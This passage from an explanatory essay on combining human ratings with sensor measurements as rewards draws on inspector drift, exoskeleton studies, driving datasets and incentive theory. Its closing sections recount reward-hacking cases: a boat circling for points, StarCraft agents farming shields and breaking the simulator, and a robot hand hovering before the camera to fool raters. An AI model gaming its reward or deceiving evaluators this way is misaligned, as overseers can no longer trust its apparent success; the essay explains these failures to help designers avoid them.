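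In later experiments, the shift appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the most consistent participants seems to have reduced the shift but didn't remove it. People's idea of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. Levari and colleagues also found that people's ideas of a threatening face and an unethical research proposal widened as examples became rarer, and *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect of the same kind.

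If inspectors counted more marks as smears as the robot's beads improved, its ratings could stay flat. After a bad week, the inspectors might become more lenient and penalize the robot too little.

Feedback explains part of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people judge whether dots were blue, both with and without feedback on each answer. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice how many of their errors are false alarms and become cautious. They think people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", so they start answering "yes" more often.

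Inspectors who rate appearance seldom get feedback, because there is often no right answer. Widening is therefore the more likely problem with appearance, while missed defects are more likely with hidden cracks or bubbles. But this rule isn't reliable. Caruso and colleagues found that people searching without feedback still became more cautious on average, though less than people who got feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more cautious when fractures were rare, while novices became less cautious.

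### The previous item and the time of day

Standards can also change within a day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. For each additional violation that inspectors cited at one establishment, they cited 1.5% more at the next. They also cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, or about 12% fewer at the fifth than at the first. Ibanez and Toffel checked that the inspectors weren't leaving the cleaner establishments until last. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit risked running past the end of the usual workday.

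A rater's previous decision can also push the next one in the opposite direction. Ibanez and Toffel describe research in which judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires were more likely to accept a case just after rejecting one. Because the direction can differ, a factory can't use a correction estimated in another field and would have to estimate the effect from its own inspectors.

Tired inspectors tend to report fewer problems, both real and false. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) studied 66 working airport screeners who judged X-ray images for up to four hours without breaks. As the hours passed, the screeners found fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and spent less time searching each image, but their ability to tell threats from harmless objects didn't measurably change.

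Ghylin and colleagues review industrial studies with mixed results. Inspectors who looked for flaws with electrical probes, and rested when they chose, showed no decline over four hours. Poultry inspectors improved at first, then slowly got worse until they were finding fewer defects than at the start.

Pace may matter more than session length. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 airport screeners work for up to 60 minutes instead of the usual 20. The screening system inserted images of known threats among the real bags, and detection of these images fell during a session only when the screeners were working quickly.

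If inspectors become more lenient as they tire, a robot that improves during the day will appear to improve more than it did. The factory can avoid this by collecting the day's beads and having inspectors rate them in random order the next morning. Order and fatigue then cause random errors, which averaging reduces. The robot has to wait overnight for its reward, which is practical for a search with a few trials a day but not for one that needs a rating before each new attempt.

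### Drift in instruments and reward models

Instruments drift for physical reasons. Dust on a lens weakens the laser line, an ageing lamp makes a surface look duller to a camera, and the tip of a contact probe wears down. A 300 mm aluminium bracket also grows by about 0.07 mm when a workshop warms by 10 °C, which is a problem if the scanner mounted on it has to be accurate to 0.1 mm.

A learner can hide this drift by adapting to it. Suppose the scanner's width readings drift upwards by 0.05 mm a month. A robot rewarded for matching a target width will make its beads 0.05 mm narrower each month, so the recorded error will stay near zero and the reward will stay high. After ten months the beads will be 0.5 mm too narrow, which is the acceptance limit.

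A weekly scan of a metal gauge of known width would reveal drift in the scanner. If the measured width is wrong, every reading since the last good check is in doubt. With weekly checks, that puts a week of data at risk, compared with more than a year's if a factory lets its annual calibration lapse.

A learned reward model doesn't drift in the strict sense, because it gives the same video the same score unless someone retrains it. But its errors can grow as the learner's attempts become less like the ones people rated, just as they can with the equations fitted to experts' grades.

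To find these errors, the factory needs inspectors to rate a random sample of new beads, because testing the model on old ones won't reveal them. Suppose the model gives 25 new beads an average rating of 4.4 and the inspectors give them 3.9. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap has a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of 0.5 is very unlikely to be chance. However, the factory can't judge the model from this gap until it knows how far its inspectors have drifted. If they have become 0.3 stricter since they rated the training beads, only 0.2 of the gap is the model's error.

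### Telling a worse product from a stricter rater

In Buser and colleagues' study, screeners sent a growing share of bags for a manual search over the four months. Passengers might have packed differently as the seasons changed, or the screeners might have become stricter. The share of rejected bags alone doesn't show which happened, but the inserted images help because they come from a known set of threats. Screeners who kept to the usual 20 minutes rejected more bags over time but didn't detect more of the inserted threats, which suggests that the bags had changed, at least for that group.

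A factory can do the same with reference parts, which it keeps and has inspectors rate again. Suppose the mean rating of new beads falls from 4.0 to 3.6 in a month. Over the same month, the inspectors' ratings of the reference beads fall by 0.3. Then

change in mean rating = change in product + change in raters

−0.4 = change in product − 0.3

so the product has changed by about −0.1. Most of the apparent decline came from the inspectors. Without the reference beads there would be one equation and two unknowns, and collecting more ratings of new beads wouldn't help.

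To see how uncertain this answer is, suppose there are 20 reference beads, each rated once at the start and once at the end, with a random error of 0.4 per rating. The estimated change in the inspectors then has a standard error of 0.4 × √2 / √20, or 0.13. If the factory also rates 200 new beads a month and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the change in the mean rating has a standard error of 0.06. Combining the two gives a standard error of 0.14 for the estimated change in the product. The factory has fairly good evidence that its inspectors became stricter, but the true change in the product, estimated at 0.1, could easily be zero.

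The calculation also assumes that the reference beads haven't aged. If they have yellowed enough to lose 0.1 of a point, the inspectors became only 0.2 points stricter and the product got 0.2 points worse. The factory can keep spare reference beads in dark, sealed storage and occasionally bring one out for comparison. Photographs don't yellow, but inspectors can't feel the bead in a photograph, and its appearance depends on the screen and the lighting.

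The inspectors must not recognize the reference beads, or they may repeat the score they remember. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers, and no radiologist reported recognizing one as an insertion. They also added the cases slowly, because many cancers at once would have changed the standard they wanted to measure. Mixing ten badly smeared reference beads into a day's good ones would change the inspectors' standard in the same way.

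The reference beads need to include borderline examples of each kind of defect, with new ones added as the robot's work changes. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, people changed their minds mainly about dots from the middle of the colour range, so a factory that kept only perfect and terrible beads could miss a large shift in ratings.

Inserted parts can also correct raters if the raters get feedback on them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, adding known targets and telling people afterwards whether they were right reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target added. A factory that wants to measure drift should withhold this feedback, since it changes the drift.

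Measurements can sometimes take the place of reference parts. If ratings fall while the scanned widths stay the same, the inspectors may have become stricter. But if the scanner has drifted, the robot may be making narrower beads, and the inspectors may be right to mark them down. An engineer who trusted the scanner would then adjust ratings that were already accurate. The scanner's readings are evidence that the inspectors have changed only if someone has checked the scanner against a gauge. An instrument that engineers keep adjusting to match the inspectors can't provide this evidence, because it drifts with them.

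### When to recalibrate

Ratings of the reference beads will vary a little from week to week even if nobody's standard has changed. A control chart helps a factory decide when the variation is too large to ignore. In the simplest kind, someone plots the mean rating each week and draws limits three standard errors above and below the original mean. If that mean was 4.0 and the standard error is 0.1, the limits are 3.7 and 4.3. A false alarm would occur about once in seven years.

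This chart detects sudden changes well. If the inspectors became 0.3 stricter overnight, each weekly mean would have an even chance of falling below 3.7, so the alarm would come after two weeks on average. A shift of 0.1 would take about 44 weeks to detect on average.

A cumulative-sum chart catches small shifts sooner because it adds up the shortfalls. To detect stricter ratings, the factory updates a total C each week:

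C = max(0, previous C + 4.0 − this week's mean − 0.05)

The 0.05 allows for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when C passes 0.5. A matching total detects ratings that become more lenient. With these values, a steady shift of 0.1 takes about 10 weeks to detect, and false alarms come about once every nine years. The table shows inspectors who gradually become stricter.

| Week | Mean rating of reference beads | C |
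|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3.82 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3.84 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 3.74 | 0.68 (alarm) |

No single week falls below 3.7, so the simpler chart would show nothing wrong. After an alarm, the factory should stop feeding new ratings to the robot until it has checked the reference beads for ageing and found out whether one inspector has changed or all of them have. It can then retrain the inspectors on agreed samples or correct their scores. It should not correct the scores after every small dip, because most dips are due to chance and each correction would add random error.

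The same charts work for a scanner and its gauge. Gauge checks take much less effort than rating reference beads, because a scan takes seconds and the readings vary less. Inspectors who rate 50 new beads a week do about 40% more work if they also rate 20 reference beads.

### What to do with old ratings

Once a factory knows that its inspectors' standards have drifted, it has to decide what to do with its existing ratings. Suppose the inspectors made 100 ratings a month for six months and became 0.1 of a point stricter each month.

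Keeping only the latest month of data removes nearly all the drift and takes no extra work. But it discards five-sixths of the data, which makes the random error of an average about 2.4 times as large. The robot also loses its record of early failures and may repeat them.

A gentler method is to discount ratings by age, for example by halving a rating's weight for every two months. By the latest standard, the average of all the factory's 600 ratings would then be 0.16 too generous, compared with 0.25 under equal weights, so discounting removes only about a third of the bias. It makes most sense when nobody kept any old beads and there is no way to measure the shift.

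If the factory kept the old beads, inspectors can re-rate a sample. Re-rating 40 of them would estimate the average shift with a standard error of about 0.09, under the same assumption about random error as before. The factory could then correct the other old ratings without re-inspecting those beads. This requires storing the beads and collecting 40 new ratings, and it works only if the beads have not aged.

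The many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity (strictness), can use all the data and model the shift by giving each inspector a separate severity for each month. With three inspectors and six months, it estimates 18 severities instead of three. It also needs some beads rated in more than one month, just as comparing two inspectors requires beads that both have rated.

Re-rating even a small sample of old beads is worthwhile before choosing a model, because it shows how the ratings have changed. If the beads keep their order and all score 0.3 lower, subtracting 0.3 from the old ratings is enough. If the inspectors now prefer thin beads to thick ones, no single correction will work, and the factory should drop or heavily discount the old appearance ratings.

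### How comparisons let a standard creep

Pairwise comparisons avoid some of these problems because a rater's strictness that day applies to both items. But they help little if the rater compares each item only with the one before it, as the food-machine operators did with their new samples.

Suppose each sealant bead is worse than the last by 0.02 on the utility scale that Erarslan and colleagues used, and an inspector compares each bead with the one before. With a just-noticeable difference of 0.04 and the random error they assumed, the inspector would answer "cannot tell" 49% of the time, prefer the earlier bead 36% of the time and prefer the later one 14% of the time. After 20 such steps the bead is 0.40 worse, but the inspector would have preferred the earlier bead only about seven times and the later one about three times. A statistical model might detect the decline from these answers,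 but they are weak evidence. If shown the first and last beads together, the same inspector would almost certainly choose the first.

Errors also build up along the chain. If each estimated difference between neighbouring beads has an independent error of 0.1, the estimated difference between the first bead and the twenty-sixth has an error of 0.5. The inspector's taste can change along the way too, with no comparison between the old taste and the new.

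Comparing every tenth bead with one preserved from the start would catch much of this gradual drift and require 10% more comparisons. Preserving a sample of the meat substitute meant freezing and reheating it, which could change its texture.

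## What it means when ratings and measurements disagree

Bead C looks the best of the three sealant beads but is the only one that fails its width limit. A weighted sum or an acceptance limit can settle that conflict without identifying its cause. The four main possible causes call for different responses.

| Cause | What it could mean for bead C | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in either signal | The inspectors scored it generously that day, or the scanner misread it | Repeat both signals and average them |
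| A quality the sensor misses | It has no bubbles, and the other beads do | Measure bubbles, or let the inspectors judge them |
| A fault the person cannot perceive | It leaks at a point nobody can see | Let a measurement decide |
| Two different goals | The inspectors want a handsome bead, and the limit exists to save sealant | Choose between the goals |

Weighting each signal by its reliability is a good way to handle noise. But if bead C leaks, no rating should make up for the leak, and if the other beads are full of bubbles, measurements from a scanner that cannot detect bubbles shouldn't override ratings from inspectors who can. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the robot chooses bead B in all of these cases, whether or not the car's owner would want it.

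### Energy cost and preference

Powered exoskeletons offer some of the best evidence on such conflicts. Researchers can ask wearers which assistance they prefer and measure how much energy the wearers use while walking. They calculate this from the oxygen a wearer takes in and the carbon dioxide the wearer breathes out, and usually subtract the energy used standing still.

In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) had ten people walk in a hip exoskeleton for ten minutes in each of nine conditions. The device helped swing the leg forwards (flexion) in four conditions, helped push it back (extension) in another four, and was unpowered in one. After each change, the wearers indicated whether they preferred the new condition to the previous one.

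The best timing for extension cut the average energy cost by 8.4% compared with the unpowered device, and the best timing for flexion cut it by 6.1%. Preference did not track energy cost (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten people preferred flexion, although extension tended to save more energy. Young and colleagues concluded that preference may be a poor way to tune an exoskeleton for energy.

The conflict looks smaller in the individual results. Among the eight powered settings, four of the ten people used the least energy with a flexion setting, so a preference for flexion was consistent with saving energy. But at least five of the others preferred flexion even though an extension setting would have saved them more energy.

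Noise could explain part of the mismatch. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) measured eight people twice in the same conditions. The two readings differed by an average of 3.5% when they wore an unpowered hip exoskeleton and 6.9% when they wore none. These differences imply a random error of roughly 3% to 6% in a single reading. If Young and colleagues' readings had similar errors, two settings that truly differed by 5% would appear in the wrong order 13% to 28% of the time.

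The wearers' answers are noisy too. In the pilot study *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, people generally rated the last walking pattern they tried as more comfortable than the first, regardless of which patterns these were. Young and colleagues randomized the order of their conditions, so this effect does not consistently favour one condition, but it still adds scatter to each person's answers.

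However, the wearers were probably responding to something real, because random errors are unlikely to make nine people out of ten lean the same way. If each person's preference between flexion and extension were a coin toss, nine or more would agree only about 2% of the time.

### When the preferred setting also saves energy

A newer study seems to contradict Young and colleagues. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 11 people who had never used an exoskeleton tune one worn at the hip. While walking on a treadmill, they adjusted four timings with a thumbstick until they found the assistance they liked best, which took 11 minutes on average. With these settings they used 16.6% less energy than with the motors giving no assistance, and every participant saved at least 12%. Liu, Li and colleagues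 (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, report similar savings of 14.5% to 15.4% over unassisted walking, after tuning six settings based on wearers' comparisons.

The findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Schäfer's and Liu's teams compared the preferred assistance with no assistance, whereas Young's team mainly compared one kind of assistance with another. Wearers in Young's study also tended to prefer powered walking to unpowered walking, and powered walking usually took less energy. Preference therefore seems to be a good guide to whether assistance helps, but not to which kind saves the most energy.

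Schäfer and colleagues also shifted each timing by 4% and 8% of a stride in both directions from the preferred setting. None of the four timings had a significant effect on energy expenditure. If energy expenditure really changes so little near the preferred setting, a learner could follow the wearer's preference there with almost no increase. But the researchers changed only one timing at a time, and they note that larger or combined changes might have had an effect.

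The participants also answered a questionnaire about their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.80 without assistance to 0.49 with the assistance they had chosen, and all but one person felt less in control.

This shows that "the human rating" can be several ratings that disagree. A learner rewarded for preference among assisted settings would not be penalized for any loss of control they all cause. One rewarded for agency alone might learn to switch the motors off. The result doesn't show that participants chose badly, because Schäfer and colleagues didn't measure agency for the settings that participants rejected, which might have scored even lower, and first-time users may feel more in control with practice.

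### Misjudged effort or other values

Young and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The wearers may have been unable to sense how much energy they were using, or they may have cared more about something else, such as stability or comfort.

*Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) tested the first explanation with ten people in ankle exoskeletons. The assistance changed every two minutes, and the wearers said whether they were exerting themselves more than before. On average, their energy use had to change by 22.7% before they answered correctly 75% of the time, though individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%. The average wearer would be right 61% of the time for a change of 9.6%, the average reduction in a decade of exoskeleton studies, and 56% of the time for a 5% change, which is hardly better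 than guessing.

The true thresholds may be somewhat lower, because errors in the energy readings make wearers look less sensitive than they are. Medrano and colleagues also cite evidence that people adjust their walking for energy savings as small as 5% without being aware of it. Even so, most of Young and colleagues' wearers probably couldn't have felt the small differences between powered settings.

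That doesn't explain why nine of them preferred flexion, so both explanations are probably right. When people can't feel a difference in energy, they are likely to choose based on other qualities.

Stability is one such quality. Miller, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, tested ankle exoskeletons on three experienced runners. They set the peak torque, or twisting force at the joint, in proportion to body mass.

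| Peak torque (newton-metres per kg) | Energy saved compared with no torque |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.7% |
| 0.4 | 15.2% |
| 0.6 | 20.6% |
| 0.8 | 24.8% |

The curve that Miller and colleagues fitted to these results is

saving = 46.24% × (1 − e^(−0.97τ))

where τ is the peak torque. It predicts a saving of 28.7% at a torque of 1.0, but they stopped at 0.8 because runners felt unstable at high torque. One who tried 1.0 in a pilot test kept mis-stepping and blamed sore muscles on "bracing to stay in the same place on the treadmill". An optimizer rewarded only for saving energy would have kept raising the torque.

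Here the runners' reports set a limit, and energy readings determined the best timings within it. For the sealant beads, measurements set the limit and human ratings determined the best result within it. Three runners are too few to show where the limit should be for other people, and bracing might use enough energy to make the curve wrong above 0.8. A sensor that counted missteps could measure part of what the runners complained about.

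Wearers' preferences also change with practice. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* describes an experiment in which people adjusted the torque and timing of an ankle exoskeleton by touching a blank grid. They didn't know what the grid controlled, but first-time users found a preferred setting in about 1 minute 45 seconds on average. They chose more assistance as they gained experience, and people who had used exoskeletons before chose much more. If more torque also saves energy while walking, practice could reduce the conflict between preferences and energy measurements. The Michigan team did not study how these choices affect energy use, leaving that for later work.

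A different measurement might explain some preferences. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, had eight people compare 12 pairs of assistance patterns. They calculated the ratio of motor power that opposed the wearer's movement to motor power that helped it. For each person, the chosen patterns had a lower average ratio than the rejected ones. An exoskeleton can calculate this ratio from its own sensors, so a learner could use it without the wearer needing a breathing mask.

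But preferences in that study were only partly repeatable. In a later check, four of the eight people did not consistently choose their preferred pattern over one whose torque built up at a different rate. Ramella and colleagues also didn't measure energy use, so the ratio is still only a possible explanation for the conflict that Young and colleagues found.

Researchers could find out whether a wearer misjudges effort by asking, for each pair of settings, which took less effort and which the wearer prefers. A wearer who thinks the more tiring setting was easier has misjudged the effort, while one who identifies the easier setting but still prefers the other values something besides low effort.

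Researchers could also show wearers their energy readings and let them choose again. Wearers who switch, and keep the new setting in later sessions, probably wanted to save energy all along. Medrano and colleagues' test suggests another check. If wearers mainly want to save energy, the preferences of people who can feel a 6% change should follow the readings more closely than those of people who need a 70% change to feel a difference.

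### Rated paths and recorded paths

Developers of automated cars face a similar conflict. They often score a planned path by its average distance from a car's recorded path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, supplements this measurement with human ratings. Its 4,021 recordings show rare situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control.

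For each situation they rated, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored each from 0 to 10. A path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters could deduct more if a path had several faults.

A new system's path rarely matches a rated one exactly, so Xu and colleagues calculate its score from the nearest rated paths:

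score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for a path, and d is the new path's distance from it as a multiple of the allowed deviation. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the allowed deviation after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. A path 0.9 metres to the side of one rated 9 also scores 9, while a path 1.2 metres to the side scores 5.7. The calculation uses whichever of the three rated paths gives the highest score and averages the results at three and five seconds. The minimum total is 4.

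Across 19 systems, Xu and colleagues found only mild agreement between path error and the rater-based score. One system, WayNet, had one of the smallest path errors, at 2.8 metres, but its rater-based score was well below most others. Another, HMVLM, had a larger path error than many systems but ranked near the top on the rater-based score.

Much of the conflict probably arises because a situation can have several good solutions, while path error measures the distance from only the recorded one. Suppose the recorded car passed 2 metres to the left of an obstacle. A system that passes 2 metres to the right is 4 metres off the recorded path, while one that drives straight into the obstacle is only 2 metres off.

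The recorded path may not be ideal. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) lists a rater-based score of 8.13 for the human driver. That score is presumably for the recorded driving, which would have a path error of zero. The score falls short of perfect partly because even the best-rated path in a scene sometimes gets only 8. *FROST-Drive* (2026) instead measures error from the highest-rated path, so two studies that report "path error" may be measuring different things.

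Simulators provide a third signal by showing what happens when a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and the score for simulated driving, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. A correlation that weak could easily be chance (p = 0.43). An automatic score that accounts for progress and collision risk predicted the simulated driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

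A better measurement can therefore remove much of the problem, though this one has flaws too. Xu and colleagues point out that it needs the position of everything on the road, which is hard to establish for a flock of birds, and that it penalizes a car for leaving the road even to avoid a crash. The simulator study is evidence against path error, but it didn't test Waymo's ratings, so it isn't evidence that the raters were right.

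The raters' judgments are limited too, because the recording showed them what other road users did, but not how they would have reacted if the car had taken a different path. A path that looks safe beside the recorded traffic might have made a cyclist swerve.

The choice of signal could affect what a system learns. Xu and colleagues report that a system trained to raise the rater-based score improved more than one trained to reduce path error, finishing at 7.99 versus 7.56. However, the comparison measured success by the rater-based score, and the systems had different training data.

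### Finding the cause

A factory or laboratory can look for the cause of a conflict in five steps:

1. Repeat both signals on the same item and on new items made in the same way. The raters shouldn't know which items are in dispute.
2. Check whether the disagreement persists in the new data alone. People notice a conflict because the scores are extreme, and extreme scores often include some luck.
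3. Ask each rater separately for their reasons, before telling them what the instrument measured.
4. Look for a missing measurement, including one that could reveal a fault the raters had no way to notice.
5. If the conflict remains, decide whose goal governs.

Doing the steps in this order saves work, because explaining a rating, such as one of the block-pushing expert's disputed choices, is of little use if the rater wouldn't repeat it. Waymo's raters have already done much of the third step, since their scoring rules tie each deduction to a type of fault.

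Raters' reasons are clues, but people may not know why they prefer something, so engineers should test a reason by changing only the feature that the rater mentioned. Searching many measurements for an explanation can also produce a false one. If engineers try 20 irrelevant measurements, each with a 5% chance of appearing to matter, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. They should therefore check that a measurement that explains the old conflicts also predicts raters' choices on new items.

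The last step is a decision about responsibility, which more data can inform but not settle. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020) searches for a gait using the wearer's comparisons rather than the mechanical energy needed to move. That is reasonable if the aim is comfort, but in rehabilitation a therapist might want a patient to work harder than they would choose to. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* notes that researchers don't know whether people who use artificial ankles prefer settings that are good for them in the long term. Until they do, a clinic has reason to check a patient's preferences against health outcomes.

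A learner can also make ratings and measurements disagree by exploiting whichever is easier to raise, so a disagreement that grows during training is especially suspect.

### What to do about bead C

Suppose four inspectors rated beads B and C, each with a random error of 0.4 of a point. Bead C's lead of 0.6 then has a standard error of 0.28, so luck could have produced much of it. The inspectors rate both beads, mixed in with others, again on two later days. In the new ratings, bead C leads by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.20. The scanner passes a check against its gauge and again measures the same widths for both beads. New beads made with the same settings give similar results, so noise is now unlikely to explain the disagreement.

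Three of the inspectors say bead C looks fuller, and the fourth mentions its shine. The factory therefore makes some thick, dull beads and thin, shiny ones, and all four inspectors prefer the thick ones. They might just like the look, or have learned from experience that thick beads seal better.

To find out, the factory fits 20 windows with beads like C and 20 with beads like B, then sprays them with water. Six of the windows with beads like C leak, and none of those with beads like B do. If both kinds of bead were equally watertight, all six leaks would be in the C group only about 1% of the time. The inspectors liked a bead with a fault they couldn't see, so the factory should keep the limit, and bead B remains its best choice.

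Even if none of the windows had leaked, the factory shouldn't relax the limit straight away. If 14% of windows with beads like C leaked, a test of 20 would still find no leaks about 5% of the time. To rule out a leak rate of 1% with the same confidence, the factory would need to test about 300 windows without finding a leak. Meanwhile, the robot should get no reward for beads like C, because scrapping a sound bead costs less than repairing a leaking car.

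If 300 windows stayed dry, the remaining conflict would be about goals. The factory might want thinner beads to save sealant, while the inspectors prefer thicker ones on car owners' behalf. The owners could then compare the beads themselves. If they can't tell B from C, or don't care, the factory has no reason to pay for the extra sealant.

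## Which signal is easier to game

A learner's program does not distinguish real improvement from gaming. The learner moves towards whichever signal yields more reward for the same effort, where effort means whatever is scarce, whether machine time, material, or the number of attempts needed to find a behaviour that works.

Suppose the sealant robot has one spare second per bead and a score that weights ratings and measurements equally. It can use the second to smooth the visible surface, which raises the mean rating by 0.8 of a point, or to slow the nozzle, which cuts the width error by 0.1 mm. On the earlier scale for combined scores, smoothing adds 0.10 and slowing adds 0.05, so the robot learns to smooth, even over bubbles that will later leak. If ratings had a weight of 0.2, smoothing would add 0.04 and slowing 0.08, so it would learn to slow down.

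The robot could also game the scanner. If the scanner measures the bead just behind the nozzle, a runny bead can have the right width there and sag a few seconds later.

### Paying workers for what is easy to measure

Economists studied this problem in people first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. Their argument has four premises:

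1. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and more attention to one makes attention to the others more costly.
2. The employer can measure one task but not another.
3. The unmeasured task is vital, so the work is worthless without it.
4. Workers put in some effort for a fixed wage, and they will divide it as the employer asks if the pay favours neither task.

If the employer pays for the measured task, the worker puts all their effort into it and none into the vital unmeasured task, so the work is worthless. The best contract therefore has no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. A bonus for finishing on time could reduce the builder's attention to detail, which no contract can measure.

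The conclusion is weaker if work on one task makes the other easier. When teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones, paying for basic skills does less damage and can even help.

Factory workers behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) added bonuses for quantity in Chinese factories and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers produced more, but at lower quality, and this tradeoff was statistically significant only among those with flat base pay. The others already earned more for producing more, which may be why the bonus affected them less.

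The fourth premise fails for a robot, because a fixed wage corresponds to giving every attempt the same reward, and a robot can't learn from that. But the rest of the argument carries over, including two remedies. An employer can encourage a neglected task by weakening the reward for the task that competes with it, or split the job so that one worker does what is easy to measure and another does the rest. A factory could use the scanner's readings to train the controller that lays the bead, and inspectors' ratings to train a separate one that finishes the surface. This works only if the finishing tool can't spoil the bead's width.

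In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) propose adding a supervisor's judgement instead. Their 1993 working paper describes how Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. Workers at Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker, earned piece rates, but in a typical year half of their pay was a bonus based on managers' views of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

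In the model, extra effort sometimes raises the measure more than it raises the worker's real contribution, and sometimes less. The ratio between the two effects averages 1 and has a variance of v. The best strength for the measured bonus, where 1 is full strength, is

k = (1 − b) / (1 + v)

where b is the strength of the bonus based on judgement. If v is 1 and there is no judgement, k is 0.5. The employer has to accept weak incentives because strong ones would often reward the wrong thing. If b is 0.6, k falls to 0.2, and the worker has much less to gain from gaming the measure.

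A firm can't make the bonus b as large as it likes, because no court can check a supervisor's opinion and the firm might refuse to pay. Engineers don't have this problem, because a robot's software applies whatever reward the rater enters. But the main version of the model assumes that the supervisor judges the worker's contribution perfectly, so a worker in the model can't earn the bonus by merely looking cooperative.

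### Rewards that leave something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, because in both cases the designer has to turn a goal into rules that can't capture all of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does serious harm. They assume that:

- people always want more of every quality, but a shared limit, such as time, means that no quality can rise forever unless another falls;
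- the reward covers only some of the qualities, and the machine raises it as far as it can;
- pushing the product far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted quality can become very bad.

Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided the omitted quality can fall far enough. This holds for any optimization method. If the process converges, every omitted quality ends at its minimum.

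One of their examples has four qualities of equal value, whose squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each quality 5, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only two of them, the machine raises those two to 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, the lowest value allowed, so the total drops to 14.1.

The theorem's assumptions only partly fit a sealing robot. Time is a shared limit, since a second spent on width can't be spent pressing out bubbles. But a bead can only get so bad, so the harm is limited. Some qualities also improve together, as looks and evenness did in Roveda and colleagues' sealing study. The theorem is best read as a warning about long optimization against a fixed reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total utility rose at first and fell later.

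### A score without a race, and a grasp without a grip

A learner can earn a high automatic score without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they used the game's score as the reward, and that score rose when the boat hit targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of finishing the race. The boat caught fire and hit other boats, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average.

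The count of targets was accurate, but it didn't measure what the researchers wanted. A similar problem arose with a physical sensor in Lin and colleagues' metal printer, where a steadier glow came with more holes in the metal.

Rewards for intermediate steps are especially risky. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward M but is followed by a very long wait, while staying at an intermediate step earns M/20 on average. A learner that maximizes average reward never goes on to the goal. Suppose the sealing robot gets 100 for each finished bead, then waits 60 seconds for the next window, and gets 5 for each second its nozzle is in the starting position. Finishing beads earns less than 2 per second, so the robot would earn more by hovering at the start.

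Engineers can patch such a reward, but the learner may find another fault. Dharna and colleagues describe learners in simulated StarCraft battles that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that grew back, so the learners let the shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers fixed this, the learners found a way to break the simulator.

Human judgement fails in a different way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward model that learned from people's choices between short clips. All the clips came from one camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

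The raters knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't see depth from the camera's angle. Some of the learner's early movements happened to put the hand in front of the object, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. This didn't require the learner to have any concept of a camera or a rater. Hovering was also much easier than closing fingers around the object, so it earned more reward for the effort. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

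Sensor measurements can be exact and still leave out most of the task. Human raters tend to judge the whole task, but only from what they can perceive.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

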